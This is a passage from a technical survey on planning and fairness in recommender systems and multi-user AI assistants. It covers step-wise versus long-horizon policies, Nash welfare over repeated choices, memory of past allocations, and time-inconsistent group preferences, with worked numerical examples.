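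The protection from the unanimity condition is also easily lost. If one user got 0.9 from x in profile A instead of 2, she would slightly prefer y. The condition would no longer apply, and the planner could choose y even though the other two objected as much as before. Among MoveOn's five million members, somebody nearly always disagrees, so the condition would hardly ever apply. It matters most in small groups like households, where the assistant can describe the plan and ask the users whether they agree. If they do, choosing y no longer overrides their wishes, even though x would still be better for them today.

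### Models in which users or providers leave

Researchers have mostly used models of recommender systems to measure how much is lost by choosing the best option at each step. In many of these models, users' tastes never change, and this policy does worse because its choices affect something other than tastes.

In Keinan and Ben-Porat's churn model, a recommendation can affect whether a user stays. It can also change the system's estimate of the user's type, because each like is evidence about that type. In the earlier example, each policy repeats a single category, so the gap between them comes from which users stay, not from better use of this evidence.

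Their proof that the ratio between the two policies' results has no upper limit uses a similar example. Everyone likes category 2 with probability 0.8. Half the users never like category 1, and the other half like it with probability $8d/(1+8d)$, where $d$ can be any positive number. Category 2 always has the higher chance of a like at the next step, and a like for it gives no information about the user. The step-wise policy therefore recommends it every time and averages 4 likes per user. Always recommending category 1 averages $4d$. With $d = 100$, that is an average of 400 likes per user, all from the half who sometimes like category 1, while the other half leave after one item.

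Planning matters most early in a session. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that if the types differ clearly enough, the optimal policy eventually settles on one category, and that the step-wise choice is optimal once the system is nearly sure of a user's type. In their experiments with synthetic data and film ratings, the optimal policy usually settled quickly. These experiments tested the planning algorithm on users whose behaviour came from the model.

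*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models content providers who quit if too few users see their work. Users' tastes stay fixed, but their options shrink. In one example, six users share three providers, each of whom needs two users per period. Matching every user to their best provider gives total welfare of $10 + 2\varepsilon$ in the first period, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. But the third provider gets only one user and quits. That user then gets nothing of value, and welfare falls to $8 + 2\varepsilon$ in every later period. If two other users accept a slightly worse match, each losing $2\varepsilon$, all three providers survive and welfare stays at $10 - 2\varepsilon$ per period. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this gives higher total welfare over the first two periods.

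Mladenov and colleagues prove that the planner in this model needs to plan ahead only once. It can find the best policy by solving a matching problem for a single period, requiring that any provider it uses get enough users to stay, and then repeating the solution in every period. The proof assumes that the number of requests of each kind always equals its average. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard (NP-hard), but they prove that a fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best welfare.

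In simulations where a few topics were popular and the rest were niche, about 34 providers survived under the step-wise policy and 42 under the planned one. Planning also raised average welfare from −5.68 to −3.40, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match for everyone. When topics were equally popular, welfare rose less, from −2.41 to −1.23. In simulations built on film ratings and Twitter follower data, planning again kept more providers and raised average welfare, though some of the best-served users were worse off.

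Recent work has extended this to populations that grow as well as shrink. In a synthetic simulation from *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, the greedy policy did worse in the long run than recommending providers uniformly at random. Random recommendations serve today's viewers badly, but they spread attention widely enough to keep providers on the platform. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), an overview of such models, describes the same remedy for groups of users or creators who are losing interest: giving them more exposure than immediate engagement would justify, so that they take part more later.

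### Novelty that wears off

Boredom changes what people want more directly, but it doesn't always require planning ahead. Suppose a household likes a dish a little less each time they eat it, the dish never regains its appeal, and eating it doesn't affect the appeal of other dishes. Each dish's future scores then form a decreasing list. The best plan for $T$ dinners takes the $T$ highest scores across all the lists, and the step-wise policy takes them in descending order. It is therefore optimal for any discount factor, even though every dinner changes the household's tastes.

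Choosing the best option at each step can stop being optimal when preferences recover after a break. Suppose curry is worth 10 if the household has had at least two weeks without it, 5 after one week without it, and 2 if they ate it last week. Pasta is always worth 4. The step-wise policy serves curry again as soon as it is worth 5, so it alternates between curry and pasta, for a long-run average of 4.5. Serving pasta twice between curries gives curry's value time to return to 10, so the meals are worth 10, 4 and 4, an average of 6.

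Preferences that grow with exposure also cause problems, as in the three-user example. In *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021) studied options whose reward first rises with use, by smaller and smaller amounts, and may later fall. The decision-maker doesn't know in advance how each option's reward will change. If one option starts with a lower reward than another but would end up with a higher one, a learner that judges by recent rewards can keep choosing the other and never reach the higher reward.

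Lindner and colleagues use "policy regret" to mean the whole gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned, including the later rewards that better early choices would have produced. This meaning is broader than the one in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*. Ordinary regret takes the sequence of rewards as given, so it leaves out the growth that the learner failed to produce.

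Lindner and colleagues' algorithm projects each option's future rewards optimistically. While an option's reward is rising, the algorithm projects that it will keep rising at the latest rate until it reaches the maximum. Once the reward starts to fall, the algorithm projects that it will stay at its current level. It then picks the option with the highest projected total for the remaining time. They prove that the algorithm's average policy regret per step shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer, provided that the observed rewards contain no noise.

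They tested the recommender case only in simulation. Each item had a fixed underlying value to the user plus a novelty effect that faded with repetition, so the item's momentary appeal changed while the user's underlying taste stayed the same. The system received noisy feedback. The algorithm clearly beat its rivals over long periods but did worse over short ones, because it spent time on items that seemed promising but turned out not to be. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) adds recovery to this kind of problem and proves bounds on the regret of a learner whose options become less effective with use and recover with rest.

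### Recommendations that shift users towards harmful content

Tastes themselves change in the model of Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. The recommender never shows harmful items. A user who rejects its suggestions, however, picks something from everything available, which includes harmful items elsewhere on the internet. The system wants many clicks and little harm, so it maximises

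$$p_{\text{click}} - \lambda\, p_{\text{harm}}, \qquad p_{\text{harm}} = (1 - p_{\text{click}})\,h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm and $h$ is the chance that a user who picks for herself picks something harmful.

If tastes are fixed, $h$ is a constant, and the objective equals $(1+\lambda h)\,p_{\text{click}} - \lambda h$, which rises with the click rate whatever $\lambda$ is. Chee and colleagues therefore prove that recommending the items the user likes best is optimal, however heavily the objective penalizes harm.

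In the full model, the user's tastes move towards whatever she has just consumed, with some pull back to her original tastes, so the recommendations now affect $h$. A harmless film that resembles harmful ones may get the most clicks today but make her more likely to choose a harmful one when she next picks for herself.

Chee and colleagues prove that a natural policy can fall short of the optimum by any amount. The policy recommends what users like best, waits for their tastes to settle, and repeats with their new tastes. This is close to choosing the best option at each step with perfect information about users. The policy takes tastes as given in each round, so it makes the same recommendations whether $\lambda$ is 0 or a million.

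They then compared policies on film data, with 100 users and the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the website IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for violence, nudity or any other category. The planning policy adjusts its recommendations step by step in whatever direction improves the settled result. The fixed policy uses the users' initial tastes throughout. The table gives the chance that a user with settled tastes picks a harmful film:

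| Genre | Fixed policy | Repeated re-optimising | Planning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 7.1% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 6.2% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Planning also got the most clicks in every genre except fantasy, so the simulated users didn't have to give up films they liked in return for the lower risk. Chee and colleagues report that planning improves their objective by up to 77%, but that is the improvement over random recommendations. Compared with the better of the other two policies in the table, the improvement is about 37% for science fiction and almost nothing for fantasy.

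The films and the initial tastes came from real ratings, but no one observed how these users' tastes changed. The changes instead followed a strong assumption that each time a user picked a harmless film, that film determined half of her new taste profile.

*First, do no harm* (2026) addresses this problem for media that could draw vulnerable people towards suicide. According to the paper, a constant penalty on harmful content can fail, or even add to long-term harm, when preferences change. Its system uses a language model to assess content in advance, then sets the reward or penalty for each item based on how vulnerable the user is.

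Users may also resist a recommender's influence on their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who do this by clicking less and less. In the long run, they stay closer to their original views but stop clicking entirely. The paper proves that this is worthwhile for people who care enough about keeping those views. Counting only today's clicks would not reveal in advance that these users will stop clicking.

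### How strong the influence is in practice

All these losses depend on how much a decision changes what follows, and there is little direct evidence about that. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on 8 million social media users in India, in which a randomly chosen group saw less toxic content than the platform's algorithm would have shown them. Those users became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, the opposite of what would happen if people's appetite for such posts followed their exposure. The paper fits a model of behaviour to these results and estimates that the algorithm has only a limited influence on what users do, and that people largely sought out what they already wanted.

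That result seriously challenges models in which one film determines half of a person's tastes. It is weaker evidence against slow change, because the experiment measured what people viewed and shared but could not follow their tastes over many years. Ignoring a small influence can still lead to worse long-run outcomes if the planner gives enough weight to the distant future, as in the example of the household that might have come to love Ethiopian food.

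Even when decisions have later effects, the step-wise policy sometimes loses little. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares a short-horizon policy with one that learns to plan ahead, for workers whose trust in the system changes as it advises them. The planning policy often did better, but the short-horizon policy remained competitive and occasionally beat it. The difference was larger for workers whose health and trust responded less to each recommendation. The short-horizon policy tended to give these workers no recommendations, while the planning policy kept advising them, and the benefits built up over time.

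## Fairness over time and the need to remember the past

The step-wise policy can fail even when its choices have no effect on people's tastes, options or membership. This happens if welfare depends on how much each person has received in total, because welfare is then not a sum over steps.

Suppose five friends eat out together ten times. Three like only curry, two like only pizza, and their tastes never change. As with the 51% majority earlier, choosing curry every time maximizes the total number of meals the friends enjoy, at 30, but the pizza lovers enjoy none of theirs.

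Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If the friends have curry at $k$ of the ten dinners, each of the three curry lovers gets $k$ dinners they like and each of the two pizza lovers gets $10-k$, so Nash welfare is $k^3(10-k)^2$.

| Curry dinners | Pizza dinners | Liked dinners in total | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
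| 7 | 3 | 27 | 3,087 |
| 6 | 4 | 26 | 3,456 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |

The product is highest when the friends split the dinners 6 to 4, in proportion to the number who like each cuisine. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a fairness condition, simple proportionality, that requires exactly this split when tastes are fixed and each person likes only one option. The condition comes from Martin Lackner's work on repeated votes.

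Maximising the product one dinner at a time would not lead to this split, because every restaurant leaves somebody with nothing that evening and the product is always zero. In other cases, maximising the product separately at each step is wasteful. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer give an example in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*. Two people each have a favourite option that is worth 3 to them and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 1 to each. The compromise has the highest product in any single round, but alternating between the two favourites gives each person an average of 1.5 per round.

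Nash welfare also requires different information from the utilitarian sum. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product, so we don't need to know how a unit on Ben's scale compares with a unit on Ana's. But each scale needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one person's utilities can change which option wins. In the opening example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, pasta has a higher product than curry, 100 to 81. Pasta still wins if we double Ben's utilities, but if we add 100 to his utility for each dish, curry wins by 2,781 to 2,100. Under the utilitarian sum, doubling Ben's utilities changed the winner, but adding 100 to them did not.

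### When tastes change before someone's turn comes

An assistant that keeps track of everyone's totals can still choose badly if tastes are about to change. Suppose it makes two choices for Ann and Ben, and welfare is the sum of their values of $\ln(1 + \text{total utility})$. This ranks outcomes the same way as Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, with 1 added to each person's total so that one person with nothing doesn't make the product zero. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measure for a simulated bakery that hands out doughnuts.

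| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | Ann gets 2 | Ann gets 2 |
| Option b | Ben gets 1 | Nobody gets anything |

Ben loses interest in option b after round one whatever the assistant does, so this is independent drift. In round one, option a gives welfare of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and option b gives $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so the step-wise choice is option a. The step-wise choice in round two is also option a, and final welfare is $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Choosing option b and then option a would have given a higher final welfare of $\ln 2 + \ln 3 = \ln 6 = 1.79$.

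If Ben had still wanted b in round two, choosing a first would have done no harm. The assistant would then have picked b, because Ann had 2 and Ben had nothing, and would also have reached $\ln 6$. It falls short here because Ben could benefit only in round one, and it had no forecast of that.

### Rules that use running totals

Freeman and colleagues studied two rules for choosing an option each round when people's valuations change and future rounds are unknown. Both rules track the total value each person has received so far. The greedy rule picks the option that gives the highest product of these totals at the end of the current round. While some people still have a total of zero, it first raises as many people as possible above zero. The other rule, Proportional Fair, comes from research on communication networks. It picks the option with the largest sum of percentage increases in people's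 totals.

The greedy rule and Proportional Fair can choose different options. Suppose Ann has 1 so far and Ben has 3. The first option would give Ann 2 more and Ben 3 more, and the second would give Ann 3 more and Ben 1 more. The greedy rule picks the first because the product of their totals would be $3 \times 6 = 18$, rather than $4 \times 4 = 16$. Proportional Fair picks the second because the sum of their percentage gains would be larger. Ann's total would rise by 300% and Ben's by 33%, compared with 200% and 100% under the first option.

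Freeman and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four conditions must choose an option that Proportional Fair could also choose. First, rescaling one person's utilities must not change the choice. Second, when everyone has the same total, the choice must stay the same if one person is replaced by several who each want only one option, in numbers that match how strongly the original person wanted each option. Third, when everyone has the same total and each person wants only one option, the most popular option must win. Fourth, people who still have nothing must get priority. The greedy rule meets only the first and third conditions. Freeman and colleagues don't prove that either rule achieves a minimum share of the best possible Nash welfare.

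Both rules take account of past dinners but not future ones, which can make the final outcome worse. Suppose one of the three curry lovers switches to pizza after the fifth dinner. The greedy rule picks three curries and two pizzas for the first five dinners, then one curry and four pizzas for the rest. The two remaining curry lovers get 4 liked dinners each, the friend who switched gets 7, and the original pizza lovers get 6 each, for a product of 4,032. Five curries followed by five pizzas would give the friend who switched 10 and everyone else 5, for a product of 6,250. A majority vote at each dinner would have produced that plan, because the pizza lovers become the majority halfway through.

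Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer's *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, an earlier version of the paper, found the same weakness in simulations with 20 people and 10 options. When valuations were purely random, or when the advantage switched between two groups every round, all the rules achieved at least 80% of the best possible Nash welfare. When one group had the advantage for the first half and the other for the second half, the greedy rule and Proportional Fair achieved less than 30%. A rule that adjusted people's weights more gradually achieved over 60%, because it let one group fall behind for longer.

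These percentages make each person's loss look larger than it is, because the product has 20 factors. A rule that gave every person 6% less than the best plan would score about 30%. On real data, in which 12 computer programs competed for two power boosts in each of 497 rounds, both rules achieved about 80% of the optimum, equivalent to a loss of about 2% for each program.

A little information about the future can improve the guarantees, even if an adversary chooses people's values. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (2020) studies goods that arrive one at a time, with a prediction of how much each person would value all of them together. Its algorithm stays within a factor of the optimum that grows logarithmically with the number of people, and no algorithm without further knowledge of the future can do much better. *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public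 Goods with Predictions* (2022) considers goods that everyone shares, as the friends share a dinner. For a given budget, the same kind of prediction improves the fairness guarantee from a factor that grows linearly with the number of rounds to one that grows logarithmically.

### When to check for fairness

Nash welfare after ten dinners does not depend on who had to wait. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose a more general way to score an AI system that serves several people, which can take the waiting into account. Their temporal pluralism scheme has three parts:

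- The status function $U$ measures how well each person has fared so far.
- The filter function $B$ decides at which steps to check.
- The extended aggregation function $W_{\text{ex}}$ combines everyone's status at all of these checks into one score.

If $\tau_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and the filter selects steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the score is

$$W_{\text{ex}}\big(U(\tau_{t_1}), U(\tau_{t_2}), \dots, U(\tau_{t_k})\big).$$

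Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. The status function counts how often each friend has been to a restaurant of the type they prefer, the filter checks these counts after every ten restaurants, and the aggregation function multiplies all the counts from all the checks. If the friends' tastes stayed fixed, the best split over 20 dinners would be 12 curries and 8 pizzas. But if the first ten dinners were all curry, the pizza lovers' counts would be zero at the first check, so the final score would be zero whatever happened afterwards.

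A long-term evaluation uses only the status at the end, a periodic one uses the status at regular intervals, and an anytime one uses the status after every step. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be impossible. If we keep multiplying the friends' counts, every sequence of restaurants gets an anytime score of zero, because somebody always has a count of zero after the first dinner.

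Alamdari and colleagues, who developed this fairness framework, show why timing can matter. In their example, two countries are each due 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then does the same for country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. The plans are equally fair when evaluated over the full four months, but the first leaves people in country B unprotected for two months. A monthly check would reveal this difference. Less frequent checks are probably acceptable when less is at stake, as with friends waiting for pizza.

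### What the assistant has to remember

In the social choice MDP, a policy depends only on the current preference profile, which is too little information in the example of Ann and Ben. Choosing $a$ in round two adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to welfare if Ann has received nothing so far, but only $\ln 5 - \ln 3 = 0.51$ if she has already received 2, and the profile is the same in both cases. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem arises with welfare functions that give extra weight to whoever has received least.

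The usual remedy is to add people's totals to the state. The reward for each step can then be the increase in welfare at that step, and these rewards sum to the final welfare. The problem is then an ordinary MDP again, but the step-wise policy is still not guaranteed to be optimal. Tastes are still exogenous, but the totals, like the household's food budget, are endogenous because every dinner changes them.

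A random choice can share the dinners fairly on average without any memory. If the assistant picked curry with 60% probability each time, the pizza lovers would get four dinners out of ten on average. But in about 5% of ten-dinner runs they would get one or none, and an assistant without a record couldn't correct this. It would also have to update the probabilities as tastes changed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a chatbot's mix of answers may likewise represent people's values at one time but not later.

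Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if the status function has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute them from the history. Totals over ten dinners meet this condition, but totals that can grow without limit do not. Even a finite memory gives a learner many more situations to learn about. Their algorithm makes this easier by reusing each experience. Because the effect of a doughnut on the totals is known, the algorithm can calculate what the same step would have been worth if the customers had started with different totals. In the simulated bakery, which had five customers, it achieved higher welfare than the other learning methods the researchers tested.

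Over long periods, keeping exact records can prevent a system from learning to share fairly. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, simulated an allocator that distributed two items per step among ten people, two of whom always valued the items highly. With exact totals, the allocator learned to share fairly over episodes of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an allocator with no memory.

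Their solution is to let the past fade. Before adding the latest utility $u_i^t$ to person $i$'s total, the system multiplies the old total by a factor $\gamma_p$ below 1:

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t.$$

If nobody can get more than $u_{\max}$ in one step, the total cannot exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the process runs. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, an experience loses half its weight after 69 steps. The allocator learned to share fairly with this setting, even over the longest episodes.

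Fading memory also changes what the system treats as fair. In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. An allocator that equalises exact totals then serves only Bob until he has caught up. Similarly, a new housemate might choose every dinner for months to make up for meals served before they moved in. Fading memory reduces this effect, but it also weakens the claim of someone who was present and underserved for a long time.

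### Whether a good past should count against someone

One could avoid these records by always helping whoever is worst off now. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, proved that this conflicts with two other attractive principles. The three requirements are:

- Pareto: if everyone does better under one plan than another, counting everything from now on, that plan is better. If everyone does equally well under both, the plans are equally good.
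- Time consistency: if two plans begin in the same way, their ranking stays the same once that shared beginning is over.
- Help for the worst-off: if everyone's consumption will be constant from now on and one person will have nothing, a transfer to that person from someone better off is an improvement, whatever happened in the past. The transfer must leave the giver with more than the recipient.

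Two people are enough for the proof, here named Al and Bill after the characters in Miyagishima's introduction. Their utility equals their consumption, and both give consumption half as much weight for each period it is delayed, so the conflict doesn't come from differing patience. Consuming a constant amount every period from the next one onwards is worth the same as consuming that amount once today, because $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$.

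| Plan | Bill's consumption | Al's consumption | Value to Bill | Value to Al |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 now, then 10 | 20 now, then 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 now, then 8 | 20 now, then 2 | 8 | 22 |
| C | 8 now, then 2 | 8 now, then 12 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 8 now, then 0 | 8 now, then 14 | 8 | 22 |

From the next period on, Al has nothing under plan A, so help for the worst-off favours B. Plans A and B begin the same way, so by time consistency B must be better today too. Bill and Al each value A and C equally, and B and D equally. By the Pareto principle, D must therefore be better than C today, and by time consistency it must still be better in the next period. But by then Bill has nothing under D while Al has 14, so help for the worst-off favours C, and the three requirements contradict each other.

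Miyagishima's solution is an alternative criterion that takes the past into account. For each person, it finds the constant level of consumption from the start of life that would be as good as their whole life under a given plan. It then ranks plans by the lowest of these levels, and the plan where that level is highest comes first. If the example starts from the first period of their lives, the levels are half the values in the table, so Bill's is 5 and Al's is 10 under A and C, while Bill's is 4 and Al's is 11 under B and D. The criterion ranks A above B and C above D, both now and later. Miyagishima proves that it is the only criterion that satisfies the Pareto principle, time consistency, a continuity condition and a narrower equity condition, which supports reducing inequality between people whose consumption is constant from the beginning.

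Under plan A, however, Al has nothing for the rest of his life because he once had a very good period. Miyagishima accepts that it can be too harsh to leave people in poverty even if they wasted their money, and notes that the criterion sometimes helps them. How often it does depends heavily on the discount factor. If Al and Bill discounted by 0.9 per period instead of 0.5, Al's level under A would be 2 and Bill's would be 9. Plan B would raise Al to 3.8 and lower Bill to 7.2, so the criterion would favour the transfer.

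The main argument for counting the past is that people are responsible for their earlier choices, such as Al's decision to spend his wealth. This argument is weaker for an assistant's users. A friend who got a lot of curry early on didn't squander anything; her tastes just happened to match the majority's. Her past dinners should still count for something, because the others have been waiting for their turn. But that justifies giving her a few dinners she doesn't like, and hardly justifies giving her nothing she likes for years.

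## Why a group's best long-term plan may not survive later review

A horizon-optimal policy achieves its result only if the planner follows it to the end. In the three-user example, a planner who switches to y and reviews the choice one step later still finds y best. Bellman's equation guarantees this whenever the same discount factor applies to everyone. But when some people are more patient than others, the plan with the highest total welfare today can look like a mistake tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened and nobody's tastes have changed.

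### Three planners and a bottle of wine

Economists first studied this problem in a single person. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights the pleasure at each date by how far away that date is. As a date gets closer, its weight changes, so the person may want to revise the plan. Strotz proved that the person will always keep to the plan only if each extra unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, as a constant discount factor does. The weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same whether the person is planning in 1956 or in 1957.

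Suppose instead that he gives full weight to pleasure this year and half weight to pleasure in any later year. He owns a bottle of wine that improves with age:

| | Open this year | Open next year | Open the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure when he drinks it | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Value judged this year | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Value judged next year | – | 8 | 6 |

This year the best plan is to keep the bottle for two years, but next year he will want to open it at once. If he doesn't foresee this, he is what Strotz calls a spendthrift. He plans to wait two years but opens the bottle after one, which is worth only 4 by his original preferences. If he does foresee it, he can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan he won't follow and picking the best of the rest. In this case he opens the bottle now and gets 5. If he can bind himself to the original plan, perhaps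 by leaving the bottle with a strict friend, he gets 6.

Strotz called binding oneself "precommitment". He saw it in Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and in his own decision to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people would precommit more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a planner naive if he re-plans without foresight, sophisticated if he foresees the re-planning, and resolute if he keeps to the original plan even if his tastes change. They study cases in which naive and sophisticated planners act the same way. The economist Robert Pollak found one in 1968, for people with logarithmic utility. Suppose such a person has 100 units to consume over three periods and again gives each later period half the weight of the current one.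 He first plans to consume 50, 25 and 25. With or without foresight, he will consume about 50, 33 and 17 unless he binds himself to the first plan.

In a closing footnote, Strotz pointed out that groups may have the same problem, for instance when politicians decide to balance the budget next year instead of this year.

### How a group's ranking can change when no member's does

Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group can contradict itself, as Strotz's drinker does, even if each member has a constant discount factor and would always keep to her own plans. Their example is a household of two, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The household can have 10 units of utility each on one day or 15 each on the next, and it picks the option with the higher sum of discounted utilities.

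| | Constantine | Patience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after tomorrow | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

The household takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, but it would wait for the 15 if both options were a day further off. In both cases, Constantine prefers the earlier option and Patience prefers the later one. The household's preference is based on the sum of their valuations, and it reverses because delay shrinks the difference in value between the options faster for Constantine than for Patience.

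The joint weight on utility $t$ days away is $0.5^t + 0.8^t$. From today to tomorrow it falls to 65% of its value, over the next day to 68%, over the next to 72%, and in the long run to 80% per day, which is Patience's own rate. Waiting a day for 15 instead of 10 is worthwhile only if this figure exceeds two thirds. The household is therefore impatient about the near future and patient about the distant future, a pattern that economists call present bias. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is

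$$\int_0^1 \delta^t \, d\delta = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is the hyperbolic curve that economists often use to describe present bias in individuals.

Adding up utilities is not to blame. Jackson and Yariv proved that if people have different discount factors, any smooth function that ranks shared streams of consumption for the group must fail at least one of three requirements:

- If everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
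- Putting the same extra period in front of two streams never changes their order.
- More than one level of patience affects the result.

The proof starts from a theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It implies that any group ranking that meets the requirement about the extra period must be a discounted sum with a single discount factor. Suppose the group's factor is 0.5, while one member's is 0 and the other's is 1. Start with a stream that gives the same amount in each of three periods, then add 1 to the first, subtract 6 from the second and add 6 to the third. The impatient member cares only about the first period and gains 1. The patient member weights all periods equally and also gains 1. But the group's sum changes by $1 - 3 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so the group rejects a change that both members want. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a case whenever the group's factor matches no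 member's. The group must therefore adopt some member's discount factor, and everyone with a different factor loses all influence.

The conflict arises only with at least three periods of consumption. With two, the group could use the average discount factor. The conflict also disappears if everyone is equally patient, however much their tastes differ.

Voting runs into a different difficulty. Add a third member with a discount factor of 0.5 and let the three vote on the following changes to the same even stream:

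| | Change in each period | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Plan C | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. The member with the middle level of patience doesn't decide the outcome, though a median voter often does when options lie along a single line. Jackson and Yariv proved that whenever no majority shares a discount factor, majority rule produces such cycles over some set of streams.

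### What people do when they choose for others

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make these choices, with 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each made 38 choices between payoffs for a group of three, and the choices determined what other participants earned. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group's members instead of relying on anyone's real patience. In a typical pair of questions, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whatever happened:

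| | Sooner option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 105, 105, 80 (sum 290) | 32, 144, 80 (sum 256) |
| Same choice, one period later | 21, 95, 80 (sum 196) | 6, 130, 80 (sum 216) |

More than a third of the participants chose the sooner option in the original choice and the later option in the delayed one, which were the options with the larger sums. Across all such pairs of choices, 75% showed present bias and only one person out of 60 was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the sum, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

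The experiment involved no actual waiting. Participants mostly saw only the final payoffs, although a control that used coloured tokens to represent the periods gave statistically indistinguishable results. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, raise the more basic objection that testing whether people abandon their plans requires giving the group the first period's outcome and then asking the same planner to choose again. The participants answered separate questions, each asked once. Their answers show that delaying both options changes a planner's ranking, but not whether the planner would reverse an earlier decision.

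### The hotel that never gets its renovation

The consequences are easier to see in an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year in place of the usual income, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. They receive the same money at all times but discount it differently, Alice by 2/3 a year and Bob by 1/3. An agent who runs the hotel for them wants to maximise the sum of their discounted incomes, in millions:

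| Years to wait before investing | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would like to invest at once and Bob would like never to invest. Compared with never investing, an investment made today is worth 2 to Alice and costs Bob 2.5. If it happens $k$ years from now, the total changes by

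$$2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k - 2.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k.$$

Bob's loss fades twice as fast as Alice's gain, so a delay makes the investment worthwhile, and the best delay is two years.

If the agent repeats the calculation a year later, the best plan is again to wait two more years, because the hotel is in the same condition, Alice and Bob discount the future as before, and the table has not changed. The same thing happens at every yearly review after that, so the hotel never expands and the total is 13.5.

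Foresight doesn't help either, because waiting is better today whatever the agent expects to do later. Investing today gives 13, never investing gives 13.5, and investing after any delay gives more than 13.5. Only an agent who can commit in advance, for instance by signing a building contract that takes effect in two years, gets 14.11.

The step-wise policy also never invests, because each year it compares a joint income of 6 with a joint cost of 2. So an agent who plans over the whole future but makes a new plan every year runs the hotel exactly as one who never looks ahead. The plan fails only because the owners differ in patience, not because they influence each other's tastes.

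Carrying out the best plan takes memory, because the hotel looks the same every year until the investment. A policy that depends only on the current state therefore applies the same rule in year two as in year zero. Such a policy can do slightly better by investing at random. With a 1/4 chance of investing each year, the expected total is 13.67. (The paper gives 1/4 as the chance of not investing, but its total is correct only if 1/4 is the chance of investing.) An agent who reviewed this policy would drop it too, because whenever the draw came up "invest", waiting a year and drawing again would be worth 13.89, while investing immediately would be worth 13.

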